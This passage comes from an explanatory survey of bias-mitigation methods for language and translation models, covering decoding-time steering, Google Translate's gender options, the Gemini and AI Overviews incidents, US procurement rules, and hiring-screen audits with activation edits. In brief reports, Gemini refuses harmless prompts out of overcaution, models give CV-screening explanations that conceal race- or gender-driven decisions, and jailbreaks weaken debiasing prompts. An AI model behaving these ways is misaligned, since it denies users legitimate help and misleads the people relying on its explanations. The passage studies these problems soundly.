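Five of the six attributes concern rudeness, sex or violence more than social groups. To measure stereotyping, Schick and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyping than the other, though later researchers found many of the pairs faulty. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyping sentence as more likely, and 50 is ideal. Self-debiasing lowered RoBERTa's score from 65.5 to 58.8 and the scores of two sizes of BERT from about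 60 to between 56 and 57. For sexual orientation, all three models got worse, and the smaller BERT went from 67.9 to 77.4. Schick and colleagues suspect that the pairs are at fault. In one pair, the sentences say that you can't trust gay guys and that you can't trust straight guys. Both discriminate, so prompting the model to discriminate makes both more likely and gives the method little basis for separating them. Some categories also have only a few dozen pairs, which makes their scores noisy.

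These results come from older language models, which only continued the text they received. A modern chatbot has had preference training and may refuse a prompt that invites it to discriminate. The comparison in step 3 would then pick out words of refusal instead of biased ones. A developer would have to check for this before relying on the method.

Self-debiasing also takes more computation for each kind of bias on the list, because each needs its own prompt inviting the model to produce that bias. With six kinds, the model makes seven predictions per token instead of one. Whether a word is suppressed depends only on the text before it, so the method can suppress "gossip" in a sentence that would have gone on to call the gossip a myth.

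### Steering with a second model

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) guided the largest GPT-2 with a smaller model of 345 million parameters, trained for the purpose. The small model predicts the next word twice, once as if the text were of the wanted kind and once as if it were of the unwanted kind. GeDi uses Bayes' rule to turn the two predictions into a probability that the text stays acceptable after each candidate word, then multiplies the large model's probability for that word by the result raised to a power. The guidance increased generation time from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token, but GeDi was still over 30 times faster than an earlier method that adjusted the large model's internal state at each step.

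Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained two small models, an "expert" on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones:

p̃(w) = p(w) × [p⁺(w) / p⁻(w)]^α / Z

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities from the expert and the anti-expert, and α is a fixed strength, which Liu and colleagues set to 2. If the anti-expert assigns "gossip" four times the probability that the expert does, the formula divides the word's weight by 16. Because the formula uses a ratio, it changes the weights of rare words that self-debiasing would hardly affect.

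GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 52.0% of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. GeDi reduced that to 21.7% and DExperts to 12.8%. Both also made the text less natural, as estimated by a larger model's perplexity, which rose from 25 to 60 with GeDi and to 32 with DExperts. DExperts also worked on a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could access only through an online service, using the probabilities of the top 100 tokens. None of the three methods would work with a service that returns only finished text.

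The steering model needs training examples. Liu and colleagues used about 160,000 toxic comments, although about 650 were enough to match GeDi. Xu and colleagues found that a steering model can also learn from the labels on such comments to mistake African American English for abuse. Self-debiasing needs no labels, but it has no protection against this mistake if the large model has already learned it.

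### Google Translate's two answers

In translation, the biased word is often "he" or "she". Turkish has one pronoun for both, so "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". The English translation has to use one or the other, and for years Google Translate used "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses. A rule for suppressing offensive words would not help, because neither pronoun is offensive and the Turkish doesn't indicate which one is correct.

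Google's answer was to show both. Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, announced feminine and masculine versions for Turkish phrases and sentences going into English, and for single English words going into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes how the sentences worked:

1. A classifier decides whether the Turkish leaves a person's gender open. A list of pronouns would not do, because "Biliyor mu?" ("Does he or she know?") contains none. Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous in this way.
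2. The system translates the sentence three times, with a tag asking for a feminine version, with a tag asking for a masculine one, and with no tag.
3. A final check compares the gendered versions. If they differ in anything except gender, even "really" against "actually", the user sees only the untagged translation.

Google had to retrain its translation model to respond to the tags, so the first version was partly a training-stage method. Because the check was strict, users got both translations for only about 60% of eligible sentences.

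The 2020 version handles gender after translation. As Johnson (2020) explains in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, the system now translates the sentence once, as usual. If the English specifies a gender that the source left open, a small second model rewrites the sentence for the other gender, and the system checks that nothing else has changed. Because the second version is edited from the first, unintended differences in wording are much rarer. Google trained the rewriter on millions of sentences with swapped pronouns, much like the swapped coreference data, but used a language model to choose between "him" and "his".

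Google measured success as bias reduction:

Bias reduction = (old rate − new rate) / old rate

For Turkish, Google's newer method reduced how often the translation system picks a gender that the source doesn't specify by 95%, compared with 60% for the 2018 method. The reduction was at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, which Google added at the same time. When the system offered two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time. All of these figures come from Google's own tests.

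Coverage was the weak point from the beginning. Slator, a translation trade publication, reported the researcher Eva Vanmassenhove's objection that "I am a nurse" still came out feminine in French and Spanish and "I am a surgeon" masculine. In Spanish, "I am beautiful" came out masculine, but "I am a beautiful surgeon" came out feminine. Google still offers gendered versions of phrases and sentences in fewer languages than single words, according to its help page. Longer texts are harder in principle, because three people of unstated gender already allow eight versions. Offering two versions also doesn't help someone who needs a single subtitle.

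Translation systems that give only one answer still strongly favour masculine forms. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) had 15 systems translate 1,827 sentences about people's jobs from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish, and most of them into French as well. All the systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate (through its API, not its website), favoured masculine forms, and only "nurse" was consistently feminine. Women are 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, yet the Spanish translations used masculine forms for the job about 24 times as often as employment figures would predict.

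Spanish and French use the masculine when gender is unknown, so grammar explains part of this result, rather than a stereotype about housekeepers. Murillo and colleagues make the same point. But a reader of the translation can't tell whether a masculine form comes from grammar or a stereotype, and the system applied the convention unevenly, making an exception for nurses.

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that newer translation models built like chatbots generally handled gender no better than older designs. Training them to follow instructions, however, reduced their tendency to default to the masculine and made them use context more.

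### Searching for the translation with the right gender

The source sentence often shows a person's gender. In "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend", "she" refers to the broker, so German needs the feminine "die Maklerin". An ordinary translation system writes the masculine "der Makler" because that form is more likely overall.

Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, looked for the correct version among translations that the system had considered and passed over. Translation systems commonly use beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences at each step and ends with a ranked list of candidates. For the broker sentence, the four best candidates differed in how they translated "client" and the pronoun, and all four had a male broker. Saunders and colleagues therefore added a second search:

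1. Translate the sentence normally.
2. List the other gendered forms of each word in the result, such as "la" for "el" and "médica" for "médico" in Spanish.
3. Search again, allowing only sentences built from those forms, so that the candidates differ in gender and little else.
4. Use a coreference program to find whom the English pronoun refers to.
5. Choose the candidate in which the most words for that person have the right gender, and break ties by the model's own probability.

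In the second search, "Die Maklerin" came third by probability, and step 5 picked it.

They tested this on WinoMT, which combines WinoBias with a similar set of English sentences. The table gives the percentage of people whose gender the system translated correctly.

| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, 4 candidates | 60.1 | 47.8 | 47.5 |
| Same candidates, chosen by gender | 65.9 | 52.6 | 51.3 |
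| Second search, 4 candidates, chosen by gender | 76.4 | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| Second search, 20 candidates, chosen by gender | 81.8 | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| Retrained model, 20 candidates | 79.6 | 62.1 | 52.8 |
| Retrained model, 20 candidates, chosen by gender | 83.6 | 73.9 | 62.9 |

The retrained model comes from earlier work by Saunders and Byrne, who tuned a translator on sentences about men and women in various professions. Searching the original model's candidate translations more thoroughly beat the retrained model in all three languages, by ten points in Hebrew. Combining the two methods helped most in Spanish. General translation quality hardly changed, but it was measured on ordinary news and talks, which contain few sentences where gender is unclear.

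The second search takes extra time, and it needs a tool for each language that handles gendered forms. It can also correct gender only when the source makes it clear. "O bir doktor" gives no clue, so showing both versions is still better. Sometimes the clue is outside the sentence. Saunders and colleagues describe a politician called Calderon, whom earlier sentences had identified as a woman. Given that fact, the program used the feminine "die" for "who" instead of the likelier "der".

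### Chatbots that revise their own answers

People who can only type into a chatbot can still ask it to reconsider its answers, even though they cannot reweight its words. In *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, Raheem (2026) compared three ways of doing this on 200 prompts in English and Urdu, with GPT-4o-mini and three small open models. Repeated criticism and revision worked better than choosing the best of several drafts or having the model audit itself against written principles, and it kept the text as fluent as before. Raheem also applied the schemes word by word to open-ended writing, where using a filter to limit checks to potentially biased words kept computation to about twice that of normal generation for the better-calibrated models.

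In *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) had one model answer each question as three personas. For a question about a grandfather and his grandson, the model answers as the grandfather, as the grandson and as a neutral member of the public. In each of three rounds, every persona reads all three answers and revises its own. The model then drops the personas and gives a final answer. This takes 13 responses per question, although most of the improvement had appeared by the end of the first round.

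The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on BBQ. For ambiguous questions, the bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of anti-stereotyped ones. For clear questions, it is the gap in accuracy between questions whose correct answer fits the stereotype and those whose correct answer goes against it.

| Prompting method | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, clear |
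|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60.1% | 90.0% | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| Told to avoid bias | 62.2% | 88.1% | 0.070 | 0.085 |
| Told to reconsider its answer for bias | 83.2% | 81.0% | 0.037 | 0.102 |
| Debate without personas | 83.3% | 83.0% | 0.034 | 0.118 |
| Several personas | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.028 | 0.088 |

The personas did best on ambiguous questions, but on clear ones the model was slightly less accurate and slightly more biased than with no intervention. Every method in the table made the model more likely to answer "unknown", including on some questions that had an answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did not have this problem and improved on all four measures.

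Most of the benefit seems to come from the neutral persona. With only a man's view set against a woman's, the small model's average bias score was 0.075, practically the same as for the bare question (0.074). Personas can also add bias. *From Single to Societal* (2025) found that models playing people in conversation trusted one another more or less depending on the assigned race and gender, and favoured members of their own group.

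Chen and colleagues also took the pair of personas from BBQ's labels, which list the groups that each question is about. A landlord's question about a tenant has no such label, so the model would first have to notice that age or religion was at stake. Self-debiasing depends on the model in the same way. Chen and colleagues suggest vaguer personas for such cases, but these have not yet been tested on open-ended answers.

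Instructions in a prompt are also fragile. In *I CAN Debias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a debiasing prompt's effect depended heavily on the model, and that under jailbreak attacks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) it made a Mistral model perform 15.86% worse. They instead fine-tune only the parameters that matter most when a model avoids a biased answer, which make up under 2% of the total. The fine-tuned model needs no special prompt or extra responses, but only someone who can change the model can use this method.

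## Google's fixes to Gemini in 2024 and 2026

Researchers test most debiasing methods on fixed sets of prompts, but the public's requests are far more varied. Google has twice had to correct Gemini, its family of AI models, after users made requests that its developers had apparently not planned for. In February 2024, the Gemini chatbot depicted historical figures as the wrong race because Google had tuned it to show a variety of people. In August 2026, when users asked Google's search engine about being alone with people of particular nationalities, it gave friendly advice for some nationalities and emergency numbers for others.

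### What Google confirmed in 2024

Google added image generation to the Gemini app in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, gave the company's account of what went wrong in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and pictures of real people. It also wanted the feature to show a range of people, and had tuned it to do so, because its users live all over the world. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

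Raghavan said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for a specific kind of person ("a white veterinarian with a dog") or for people in a particular historical or cultural setting. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

Together the two faults could easily look like hostility to one group. *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* (Fox Business) described images that often played down or left out white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke". Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February and published Raghavan's post the next day. In it, he denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any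 group, and promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

### What outsiders inferred

Raghavan wrote that Google "tuned" the feature but did not explain how. Outsiders suspected prompt transformation, in which software rewrites a user's request before the image model receives it, for example by adding "of various ethnicities". An essay from the Australian Academy of the Humanities, *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, points to Gemini's Indian popes and Asian Vikings, but says nobody knows for certain whether Gemini worked this way. It adds that a company might choose this method because large, ethically sourced collections of diverse faces are hard to build and retraining a finished model is often impractical.

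The pictures alone don't show whether the fault came from a rewriting step or from the model's training, because fine-tuning on varied images could also produce Asian Vikings. Google could change a rewriting step quickly, but correcting the model's parameters might require more training. Google's decision to suspend all images of people is compatible with either explanation.

### Why one rule for every request fails

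Varying people's demographic group is a reasonable default when a request leaves the group open, but it produces errors when the user has stated the group or when history largely determines it.

| Request | What determines the person's ethnicity | Does random variety fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | Nothing in the request | Yes |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | The user's words | No |
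| A Viking | Mostly history | No |

Suppose a rule picks one of four ethnic groups at random for each picture, and only one of the four is right when the request settles the matter. Every dog walker is then acceptable, but three in four Vikings are wrong. If one request in 20 settles the group, the overall error rate is

0.05 × 0.75 = 3.75%

A developer who tested the rule on typical requests would find more than 96% of the pictures fine. All the errors would occur on the requests where users can most easily spot them.

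It is easy to write exceptions for prompts that contain words such as "white", but "Viking" and "pope" don't mention race, so the system needs some historical knowledge to recognise that variety is out of place. Google had dealt with a narrower version of this problem in translation, where a classifier first decided whether a Turkish sentence left someone's gender open. Images are harder because many prompts only partly determine what the people should look like. For example, a crowd at a Norwegian football match in 1950 would have been mostly white, but any one person in it might not have been.

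Other methods can fail in the same way. The learned rewriter changed a historical fact when it turned Queen Victoria into "King Victor", and preference training can overcorrect. Newer benchmarks therefore test whether a model can distinguish justified differences between groups from unjustified ones.

### The search answers of August 2026

The second incident involved AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. Users noticed that Google gave different answers depending on whether they asked if it was acceptable to want only a white doctor or only a Black one. Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) that Google blamed the websites behind the answer. There had been a similar complaint weeks earlier.

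In August a Reddit user found that searches such as "I'm alone with an African" produced safety warnings. Tangermann and Christian (2026) reproduced the result for the news site Futurism in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. Journalists and users then tried many other groups.

| Person named in the search | Google's advice |
|---|---|
| Briton | Offer tea and remark on the weather |
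| Italian | Enjoy the Italian charm, but trust your intuition if you feel unsafe |
| Haitian | Nationality makes no difference |
| Algerian | If you feel in danger, call the police or text an emergency number |
| African | If you feel unsafe, lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services |

The contrast was slightly less stark than the headlines suggested, because the Italian answer also mentioned safety and the African one said that being alone with someone is a concern only if the user feels threatened or uncomfortable. But nothing in the searches justified an answer that led with charm for an Italian and with the police for an Algerian.

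Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, a Euronews report, dates the users' tests from 23 August, but the affair began earlier:

- **20 August:** Futurism published its report. Google replied to complaints on X that "the results for this type of search are not what they should be", and said it was working on improvements.
- **23 August:** The French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video comparing the Italian and Algerian answers, which spread the story in France. On the same day Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, reported in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) that nationality searches had gone neutral after Futurism contacted Google.
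- **26 August:** HuffPost repeated the searches and got requests for more context or generic replies, according to Hajdari.

It is unclear whether the first correction missed French searches or whether the comedian had recorded hers before it took effect.

### Explaining the different answers

Google told Futurism, according to Shopifreaks, that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. This may explain why a search engine offered emergency numbers at all, but the search about a Briton also contained "alone", so something else must have determined who got the warning. Google also argued that answers varied with the exact search and that the problem was not specific to any one group. A search about someone from Virginia Beach, a US city, partly supports this, because it still produced the warning after the nationality searches had begun to return neutral results. It also suggests that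 Google corrected the nationality searches without fully removing the underlying trigger.

The search researcher Bhaskar Mitra reproduced a harmful answer about being alone with a Muslim but got no such answer for a Christian or a Hindu. This difference may be partly due to chance. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (Mitra, 2026), he notes that other users reported harmful answers for other religions. He thinks results almost certainly vary by place, time and user, and that Google may also be sampling its answers instead of always choosing the most likely one.

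A single pair of screenshots is weak evidence because the answers are sampled and can vary between searches. Suppose 30% of answers contained a warning whatever the nationality. Someone who searched once for an Algerian and once for an Italian would still get a warning for the Algerian and none for the Italian 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7), and people mostly share the striking pairs. But several outlets generally got warnings about Africans and South Asians and harmless advice about Westerners, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

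Google could have detected this with the word-swap test that Garg and colleagues used on toxicity classifiers. Running the search 20 times for each of 200 nationalities would take only 4,000 queries, which is trivial for a search company. Giving every group the same answer would also be a good fix here, because nationality has no bearing on whether the user is safe. The same fix would fail for a question about what to cook for a Muslim guest, just as applying the same variety to every group failed for Vikings.

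### How other companies' models answered

The French technology site Next extended the test to the Gemini chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, reports that all three favoured the Western nationalities tested over several African ones, to varying degrees. All three also presented Roma people as dangerous.

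Only Gemini responded directly to the statement "I'm alone with…". Next had to rephrase it as a question to get comparable answers from ChatGPT and Claude, so ordinary users were less likely to encounter the stereotype with those two. Their answers are still evidence that the associations are not unique to Google.

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from a study of 23 models from ten providers. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, which sells AI testing and so has a commercial interest in finding faults, although they have released their code and data for others to check. LeMagIT linked the study to the Google affair in *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables »* (2026).

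Le Jeune and colleagues looked for stereotypes across many stories:

1. They asked each model for short stories in which they fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income. With 79 possible values and 36 situations, such as a job interview, this gave 2,844 stories per model in each of ten languages, or about 650,000 in total.
2. Three language models read each story and recorded the character's other traits.
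3. Statistical tests identified pairs of traits that occurred together unusually often.
4. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype.

The third step uses a ratio called lift:

Lift(a, b) = P(B = b | A = a) / P(B = b)

If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, and called a pair harmful if its median rating was 4 or more out of 5.

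All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve linked Jewish characters with finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half the models, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Giskard's summary (2026) classes 118 of 1,580 distinct associations as harmful, or about 7%. The paper also gives a figure of 15%, apparently by counting an association once for each model that produced it.

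These numbers do not measure how often a user sees a stereotype. One story about a Jewish banker may be harmless, and the problem appears only when a model writes many of them. Lift also compares a model's stories with its other stories, not with the real world. The study did not test safety advice, so it supports the claim that different companies' models share stereotypes but does not explain the particular answers about Algerians.

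In its results, about half of the harmful associations a model produced were confined to one or two languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. A company that checks its correction only in English could therefore leave other stereotypes in place for French or Hindi speakers. The true number of harmful associations may be higher than reported, because the raters were British, 90% of them white, and may not have recognised stereotypes from other societies.

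Le Jeune and colleagues also tried two instructions in the prompt. Asking for diverse and inclusive characters left the number of harmful associations about the same, while forbidding stereotypical depictions tended to reduce it. If this carries over to images, Google's 2024 aim of showing a range of people may do less against stereotypes than a direct instruction to avoid them.

Asking a model to check its own stories is less promising. The models' harm ratings broadly matched the panel's, with a correlation of 0.62, but they were too low for stereotypes about religion, immigration status and income, and slightly too high for those about gender.

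### The US order on "woke" AI

In the United States, overcorrection became a question of federal purchasing. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order warns that "ideological biases or social agendas" built into models can distort their output. Axios, in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), reported that agencies may buy only language models developed under two principles:

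- **Truth-seeking**, which includes giving priority to historical accuracy.
- **Ideological neutrality**, which the order contrasts with sacrificing accuracy to "ideological agendas".

The order applies to what the government buys and expresses reluctance to regulate models sold to everyone else.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, set out the purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require contract terms on the two principles and to create a way for staff to report outputs that violate them. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memo bans no particular model. Vendors mainly have to disclose how they built, trained and modified their models.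 The exemptions include models acquired under free, open-source licences and the Defense Department's national security systems.

Hickok (2026) objects in Lawfare that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. According to CDO Magazine, researchers and industry experts have also questioned whether real neutrality is technically possible and whether the policy could hurt American competitiveness.

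The doubt about neutrality seems justified for some of the requests that Gemini handled badly. A picture of a Viking can be judged by historical accuracy, but no fact determines what a dog walker should look like when the prompt doesn't specify. As with pronouns for occupations, the developer has to choose a target, and people with different politics would call different choices neutral.

Agencies have begun to apply the rules. In May, the Department of Energy issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) to carry out the memo. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the OMB memo as expiring on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

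## Language models that screen job applicants

Anyone could repeat the searches that embarrassed Google, but applicants whose CVs a language model turns down usually get only a rejection or no reply, and cannot tell whether their name made a difference. Researchers therefore test these models with invented applicants.

### How a name-swap audit works

An auditor makes copies of a CV that differ only in the applicant's name, then compares how often the system selects each version. Social scientists first used the method on human employers. In a well-known experiment from 2003, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out CVs under names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal. The measure is a simple difference:

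Bias = (share of CVs accepted with a Black name) − (share of the same CVs accepted with a white name)

Only the CVs whose outcome changes with the name affect the result. Suppose a model reads 100 CVs and accepts eight of them only under the Black name and two only under the white name. The bias is (8 − 2)/100, or six percentage points in favour of Black applicants. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired decisions, compares the two counts:

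(8 − 2)² / (8 + 2) = 3.6

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so this result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. An employer who audits 100 CVs could easily overlook a six-point gap.

Auditors don't need to know which applicants are qualified, because both versions of each CV list the same qualifications. For the same reason, the audit cannot show whether the model picks good candidates, and a screener that accepts CVs at random would pass.

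### Prompts that worked in simulated decisions

Early results suggested that a few sentences in the prompt could solve the problem. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about matters such as job offers, loans and parole, in which "yes" was always good for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, and put the resulting 9,450 questions to Anthropic's Claude 2.0. In a second version, names signalled race and gender.

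They converted the model's probability of answering "yes", p, into log-odds:

log-odds = log[ p / (1 − p) ]

The discrimination score is a group's average log-odds of a "yes" minus the average for 60-year-old white men. A score of 1 means the group has a 73% chance of a "yes" where those men have a 50% chance. Log-odds make an advantage easier to see when nearly everyone gets a "yes", because a probability of 95% can rise by at most five percentage points.

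Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men, and it disfavoured people over 60. The racial differences were much smaller when only a name signalled race, and for Black names the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Several additions to the prompt removed most of the discrimination. One stated that discrimination was illegal. Another stated that the personal details were there because of a technical quirk, with an instruction to decide as if they had been removed. With either addition, the average score was about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. The new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model was not simply giving everyone the same answer.

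The profiles were only a paragraph long, however, and Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents such as CVs might give different results.

### Realistic details brought the bias back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested anti-bias prompts on real CVs. They took 120 CVs from information technology, dropped nine very long ones to save memory, and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Seven models then had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to interview each candidate.

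Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, one came from Tamkin and colleagues, and the longest explained why favouring any group was wrong. In the realistic condition, the prompt also named the employer and the job's location and quoted the company's careers page. The table shows results for Meta, averaged over the four instructions, in percentage points. A negative number means the model favoured white applicants.

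| Model | Black over white, simple prompt | Black over white, Meta's details | Women over men, Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

Gemini favoured Black applicants by 10.8 points even when given the instruction from Tamkin and colleagues, which explicitly forbids discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups. The instructions were not enough to prevent bias, but every condition included them, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

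Part of the increase may come from the models becoming stricter. Mistral accepted 87% of CVs with the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's details, and a stricter screener has more borderline cases in which a name can change the decision. But this does not explain the whole increase, because Mistral's racial gap still grew from about 0.17 to 0.49 in log-odds.

The commercial models' preference for Black and female applicants is also puzzling. Karvonen and Marks deleted the praise of diversity from the Meta careers page text, but the preference remained about as large. Tamkin and colleagues had suggested two explanations for similar results in Claude 2.0. The people who rated its answers during preference training may have had unusual views, or training against racism and sexism may have generalised too far, which would be another case of overcorrection. Neither team tested these explanations.

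Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the racial gap in some cases. With Meta's details, the gap fell to 0.2 points for Gemini and 3.8 for GPT-4o. When the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gap was 7.2 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o. With one of the four instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of the Black applicants and 6.3% of the white ones, so a gap of about six points meant that Black applicants were twice as likely to get an interview.

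The written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision depended on the applicant's race or gender, and found no explanation that mentioned either. In one case, the model accepted a CV from "Tamika Williams" because her military IT skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected the same CV from "Todd Baker", partly because his experience was mainly military. An employer who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

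### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' calculations while they ran. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. The edit resembles the projection methods that other researchers had used on job classifiers, but it needs no retraining. It has four steps, which they carried out for race and for gender:

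1. Give the model the short decision questions from Tamkin and colleagues, and calculate its average activation at each layer for each group. For race, call the averages r₁ (white) and r₂ (Black).
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its usual spread (the standard deviation), and rescale the list to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁ · u + r₂ · u).
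4. When the model reads a CV, move every activation to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers, and the averages are (4, 2) for white applicants and (2, 2) for Black applicants. The direction between the averages is (1, 0), and the midpoint along it is 3. Setting the first number to 3 changes (4.5, 1) to (3, 1) and (1.8, 5) to (3, 5). The first number no longer distinguishes the applicants, and the second, which might represent experience, stays the same.

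Ordinary projection would set the first number to 0, well outside the range the model normally produces. Karvonen and Marks found that this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers.

The edit lacks LEACE's guarantee. Step 2 divides by the spread, so u usually differs in direction from the line between the two averages, and some of the difference between the averages can remain in other directions. The evidence for the method is therefore the decisions it produced. The table again uses Meta's details. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

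| Model | Black over white, after the edit | Women over men, after the edit | Change in MMLU score | CVs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.2 | 0.7 | −3.7 | 53.5%, 67.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.6 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 39.7%, 32.9% |

The edit also worked when the employer was General Motors and the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates, even though the directions came from short artificial questions, many of them unrelated to jobs.

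Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5 points, but that is true only of averages over the four instructions. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, and with another it favoured men by 3.2. These biases partly cancel out in the average of 0.7. A real employer would use one instruction, so the results for single instructions matter more than the averages.

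The edit also changed overall acceptance rates. Karvonen and Marks attribute this mainly to the correction of the bias, but two groups' rates can be equalised without changing the overall rate. Mistral's acceptance rate for Black applicants fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while its rate for white applicants hardly moved. Gemma-3 12B accepted far more applicants of both races, and its rate for white applicants rose from 48.3% to 66.9%. Nobody had judged which applicants deserved an interview, so the experiment can't show whether either change improved the decisions. An employer would have to check this before using the edit.

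The method also worked when the CV gave a less direct clue to race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni group. Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, suggested a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory suggested a white one. Before the edit, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse by 7.6 points. Afterwards, they slightly favoured those from Georgetown and Emory, by 1.0 and 2.1 points respectively. Colleges also differ in prestige, but if that were the main cause, an edit along a race direction would probably have had less effect.

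An employer that rents GPT-4o or Claude would have to persuade the supplier to make this edit.

### Editing single neurons

In 2026, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* proposed a more selective edit. It changes individual neurons, each of which is one number in an activation, and only at the last layer before the model predicts a word. One version works as follows:

1. Collect words that make the model confident about a person's group, such as "gentle" and "nurturing" for gender.
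2. State a person's gender and have the model choose among those words. Let D measure how far its probabilities differ between men and women.
3. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to D. To do this, raise the neuron's value h from zero to its normal level and average the effect on D along the way:

 Score = h × average of ∂D/∂h

4. Fix the neurons with the highest scores at a constant value, whatever the text.

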